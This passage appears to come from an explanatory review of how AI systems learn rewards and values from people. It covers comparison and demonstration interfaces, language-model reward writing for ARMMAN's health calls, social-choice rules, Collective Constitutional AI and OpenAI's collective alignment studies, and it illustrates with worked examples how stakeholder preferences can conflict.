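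Most of the interfaces in these studies would hide such a case. Merker and colleagues gave participants two buttons, one for each run, so someone who could not decide still had to press one. Wavering answers then count as evidence, under the Bradley-Terry formula, that the runs are about equally good. A third button for "I can't say" would at least record the difficulty. A designer could also show officials the exchange rate their answers imply and let them reconsider. The comparisons would then help officials work out a policy instead of measuring one that already exists. The objection is much weaker for coffee and laptops, where people mostly know what they want and only the robot lacks that information.

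### What each method asks of a person

| Study | Time and effort | What the person knew beforehand | What the person looked at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merker and colleagues, comparisons | 10 choices per task | Four objectives and three good runs | Pairs of simulated runs |
| Merker and colleagues, demonstrations | 3 demonstrations per task, about 15 seconds each | Four objectives and how to guide the arm | Nothing, or the robot's current behaviour |
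| Tung and colleagues | 6 choices per task | Which objects or surfaces to avoid | Pairs of paths drawn as arrows |
| Mirenzi and Admoni | 8 lessons per condition | The correct arrangement | The robot's statements, in some conditions |
| Martín-Urcelay and colleagues | 4 comments per path | The correct path and, for the best results, how to phrase comments | The agent's latest path |
| Li and colleagues | A written interview | Their own wishes | Questions, sometimes with example cases |
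| Dennler and colleagues | About 18 minutes for four signals | Nothing in particular | A library of behaviours |

Comparisons need the least skill, but they are not necessarily less tiring than demonstrations. Merker and colleagues compared workload ratings from their two studies. Physical demand was rated 3.8 out of 100 for explained comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload did not differ significantly, at 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations. Without physical demand, the ratings were closer, at 20.1 and 22.7.

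The number of questions also matters. At 27 seconds each, ten comparisons take less than five minutes, while the 1,000 that EARS might put to a language model would take a person seven and a half hours. Active selection makes it practical for a person to answer by reducing the number of questions. However, the published savings come from tasks with at most a few dozen features, and in Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of features.

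For a public policy, the hardest requirement to meet is giving people behaviour they can inspect. A robot's path takes a few seconds to watch, and its faults are visible. A lockdown run covers 192 days, and an official would have to judge it from charts or totals that a designer had selected. If the charts left out school closures, the learned reward would ignore them too, however carefully the official answered each comparison.

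## What if stakeholders want different things?

The methods in the previous section learn one person's wishes at a time. A lockdown affects many stakeholders, and they may all approve the same description while wanting different policies.

Suppose a hospital director and a headteacher both endorse the sentence "protect health but avoid needless restrictions". Both would score a lockdown with the formula used earlier, but the director gives critical cases a weight of 20 and the headteacher gives them 10. In the earlier comparison of two fixed stages, the headteacher would prefer stage 1, with 0.4% of people critically ill, by 0.0029 points a day. The director would prefer stage 2, with 0.2% critically ill, by 0.0171 points a day.

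Both stakeholders have understood the sentence correctly, but they disagree about which restrictions are needless, which the sentence doesn't specify. A language model that turns the sentence into a reward function has to pick a weight, and any weight will favour one stakeholder over the other.

### From a planner's sentence to a list of calls

ARMMAN, a non-profit in India, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. Health workers also phone some of the women to keep them listening, but there are far more women than the workers can call. Researchers model this as a restless multi-armed bandit. Each woman is an "arm" that is either engaged or not, and her state can change whether or not anyone calls her. The agent decides whom to call within a fixed budget. ARMMAN's usual reward gives one point for each engaged woman, so everyone counts equally.

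*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets a planner change these priorities with a sentence. A language model, Gemini Pro, takes the sentence and a list of the women's recorded features, such as age, income and language, and writes two reward functions. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each. A simulation shows how much of the total engagement comes from each age, income and education group. The language model compares these figures with the sentence, picks the better reward function and uses it as an example for the next round. Unlike Eureka, the system doesn't need a success measure written in code.

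The researchers tested 16 sentences, each with a hidden reward that represented the planner's intent. A score of 0 means a policy did no better than random calls, and 1 means it matched a policy trained on the hidden reward. ARMMAN's equal-weight reward averaged 0.57. The language model's rewards averaged 0.87 without revision and 0.93 with it (an appendix table gives 0.85 and 0.92).

Behari and colleagues prepared the sentences and hidden rewards themselves, and worked with ARMMAN to keep the sentences close to health experts' goals. All the tests were simulations based on anonymised data from 7,668 mothers.

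In the hidden rewards, a mild phrase can also stand for a strong preference. One instruction is to "slightly focus on the oldest" while still prioritising everyone. Its hidden reward gives 2.1 points for an engaged woman in the oldest group and 0.1 for any other engaged woman, a ratio of 21 to 1. In an example from the paper, the language model wrote a reward with a ratio of 1.2 to 1, which is arguably a better reading of "slightly".

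The ratio can decide who gets a call. Suppose a call would raise the chance of engagement by 2 percentage points for an older woman and by 30 points for a younger one. Looking only at the next step, the hidden reward values the first call at 2.1 × 0.02 = 0.042 and the second at 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030, so the older woman gets the call. With the ratio of 1.2 to 1, the values are 0.024 and 0.30, and the younger woman gets it. A planner and a health worker could both approve the sentence and be thinking of different women. (In ARMMAN's programme, every woman still gets the automated messages and can request a call.)

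A high score can also hide a change in who benefits. Another sentence required the model to infer who might be hard to reach by phone. The hidden reward favours women whose phone belongs to their husband or family, but only about 6% of the features in the generated rewards matched it. The policies still scored 0.92, and Behari and colleagues suggest this may be because the model found features that correlate with the right ones. A woman with the intended feature but not the substitute would lose her priority.

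### Choosing among rewards with an explicit rule

Some requests name two groups, such as women with low incomes and older women. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) found that the Decision-Language Model handled such requests unpredictably. It sometimes strongly favoured one group, and sometimes picked a reward function even though another candidate was better for both.

The Social Choice Language Model separates writing rewards from choosing one. A language model writes 20 candidate reward functions, four in each of five rounds. A scorer then rates every candidate on how well it meets each clause in the request. In the more accurate version, the system writes a separate reward for each clause and simulates how much a candidate's policy raises that reward compared with ARMMAN's usual policy. A rule from social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences,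 then picks the winner. The planner selects one of three rules: the highest sum of scores (utilitarian), the highest product (Nash) or the highest minimum (egalitarian).

With these invented scores, each rule picks a different candidate:

| Candidate | Gain for low-income women | Gain for older women | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 2% | **32** | 60 | 2 |
| B | 22% | 7% | 29 | **154** | 7 |
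| C | 12% | 12% | 24 | 144 | **12** |

Verma and colleagues also prove that moderate errors in the scores cause only a limited loss. If every score is between α and 1/α times its true value, the selected candidate falls short of the best one by at most 1 − α² under the chosen rule. For α = 0.9, the loss is at most 19%.

Each simulation based on ARMMAN's data covered 2,100 women over 12 weeks, with up to 210 calls available a week. The researchers also tried adding clauses to ask the system not to shift benefits between groups that the request did not mention, such as women with different levels of education. The table shows the average results.

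| Method | Gain for the prioritised groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | 6.8% | 0.30 |
| The same, with extra clauses in the prompt | −0.3% | 0.28 |
| Social Choice Language Model (sum rule) | 13.1% | 0.32 |
| The same, with extra clauses scored separately | 15.4% | 0.10 |

Adding the clauses to the prompt cancelled the benefit to the prioritised groups and barely reduced the side effects. Scoring the clauses separately cut the side effects by about two-thirds and kept the benefit. So a language model that can write good candidates may still be poor at choosing between them when the aims conflict.

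However, the "voters" in this system are clauses, not people. The researchers generated the requests from a template that combined high or low values of age, income and education. Verma and colleagues write that the system could easily handle requests from several users, but they did not test this. With several users and one vote per clause, a stakeholder who writes three clauses would have three times the influence of someone who writes one. The system allows clauses to have different weights, but someone has to choose them.

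### Principles from the American public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to write the principles for a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 US adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

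Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Each participant had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before adding new ones. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, unclear or impossible to act on by changing a constitution, which left 275.

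To choose among these, an algorithm first sorted the participants into groups who voted alike, and found two. The score of a statement, called group-aware consensus, is

consensus = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

The paper lists 708 people in one group and 386 in the other. These add up to more than 1,002, which the paper does not explain. Suppose everyone in the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement. Overall agreement is about 86%, but the consensus score is only 0.60. If 86% of each group agree with a second statement, overall agreement is the same but the score is 0.74. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would be included.

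*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this objection, but it protects only the groups that the algorithm finds. If 5% of the people in each group strongly object to a statement and everyone else agrees, the score is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, and the statement passes easily.

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions to a judge model. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Merging kept popular ideas from gaining extra weight through repetition. But it also left the principles unweighted, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some probably matter more to people than others.

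About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters saw little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. It also explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model declined to answer.

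It is hard to tell how closely the model followed what people asked for. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had investigated how closely such models follow specific principles in their constitutions. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and they warn that people may agree on a principle but not on how to apply it. The director and the headteacher, for example, would both have voted "agree" on their shared sentence, giving it a perfect score.

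Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT* describes another way to combine public values, one designed to seek out disagreement. 500 Americans answered questions about divisive cases, such as how a chatbot should respond to a request for advice about abortion. The process compiles the intuitions identified as wisest into a "moral graph", but this still requires a way to decide which intuitions are wiser.

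### Rankings from people in 19 countries

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers rather than principles. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests on which reasonable people might disagree. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. A model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec.

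On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The average does not show how the disagreement was distributed, because it would be 80% whether everyone disagreed with a fifth of the rankings or a fifth of the people disagreed with all of them.

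OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec in two ways. In one, a model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the Model Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed subtler points, for example that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but this approach is hard to extend to many more participants.

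OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred some and rejected others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included updated guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. It also weighed risks that participants could not see in single conversations. For example, a political message may seem harmless to someone who reads it once, but a system that produces millions of them could manipulate an election.

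The proposals focused on preferences that participants shared, and OpenAI left disagreement among them for later work. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, took this up with data from the same study. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. The full dataset keeps conflicting criteria and gives each one a weight of

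average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion that 16 people rate 6 on average gets a weight of 6 × 2 = 12. But if eight of them rate it 10 and the other eight rate it −10, its weight is 0, the same as a criterion that nobody cares about.

A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, non-conflicting criteria for each request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted the answer to include the Islamic context. The shorter version includes neither criterion.

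In a follow-up with 982 people, scores from either version predicted slightly more than 60% of individual choices between two answers and matched about 75% of the pairwise orderings in a ranking averaged over the whole group. So the criteria described the group better than its individual members, as expected when members disagree.

### Merging texts, rewards or rankings

Merged texts are the easiest for stakeholders to read and debate. But a procedure that keeps only widely accepted statements leaves out the disputed issues that most need a decision, and it usually doesn't assign weights to the statements it keeps. The language model that applies the text therefore makes the trade-offs, and the people who agreed on the text may never find out how.

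Merging rewards keeps the trade-offs but requires a common scale. Adding the director's and the headteacher's rewards puts stage 2 ahead by 0.0171 − 0.0029 = 0.0142 points a day. Multiplying the headteacher's reward by 10 would not change the headteacher's ranking of policies, but it would put stage 1 ahead by about 0.011. When rewards are learned from preference labels, the scale reflects how consistently a person answers, so a simple sum would give more influence to whoever answers most consistently.

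Verma and colleagues avoid this by measuring percentage gains over the usual policy, but percentages favour groups that start with little. An increase from 10 engaged women to 20 is a 100% gain, while an increase from 100 to 150 is only a 50% gain. Stakeholders would disagree about whether that is fair.

Rankings need no common scale, because each person only has to put outcomes in order. They lose the strength of people's preferences, so two people who barely care can outvote one who would suffer badly. Majorities can also contradict each other. Suppose three officials rank a strict, a moderate and an open policy:

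- Official 1: strict, moderate, open
- Official 2: moderate, open, strict
- Official 3: open, strict, moderate

Two of the three stakeholders prefer strict to moderate, two prefer moderate to open, and two prefer open to strict, so each policy loses a majority vote to one of the others. Averaging each policy's position across the three rankings, as Hitzig and colleagues do for the crowd's ranking, gives a three-way tie.

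An agent also needs a reward for runs that nobody has ranked, so someone has to fit a reward function to the rankings. Fitting it with the Bradley-Terry formula treats disagreement as noise. If 60% of people always prefer stage 2 and 40% always prefer stage 1, the fitted difference in return is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. One person who chose stage 2 60% of the time would produce the same number. Nobody can therefore tell from the reward model whether the public is divided or undecided, although the two call for different responses.

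Stakeholders' preferences do not always have to be merged. OpenAI already lets users personalise its chatbots, and suggests that future specifications could define several defaults for people with different values. Separate defaults or settings cannot settle a dispute over a lockdown, which applies to both the director and the headteacher, or over ARMMAN's calls, because a call made to one woman is not available to another.

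For shared decisions like these, the social-choice approach at least makes the rule for compromise visible, so people can argue about it before the agent acts. But in the example with candidates A, B and C, whoever chooses the rule also chooses the winner. Verma and colleagues leave that choice to the user, which works for one planner with two aims. The director and the headteacher would first have to agree on a rule, and each could work out in advance which rule favours their own policy.
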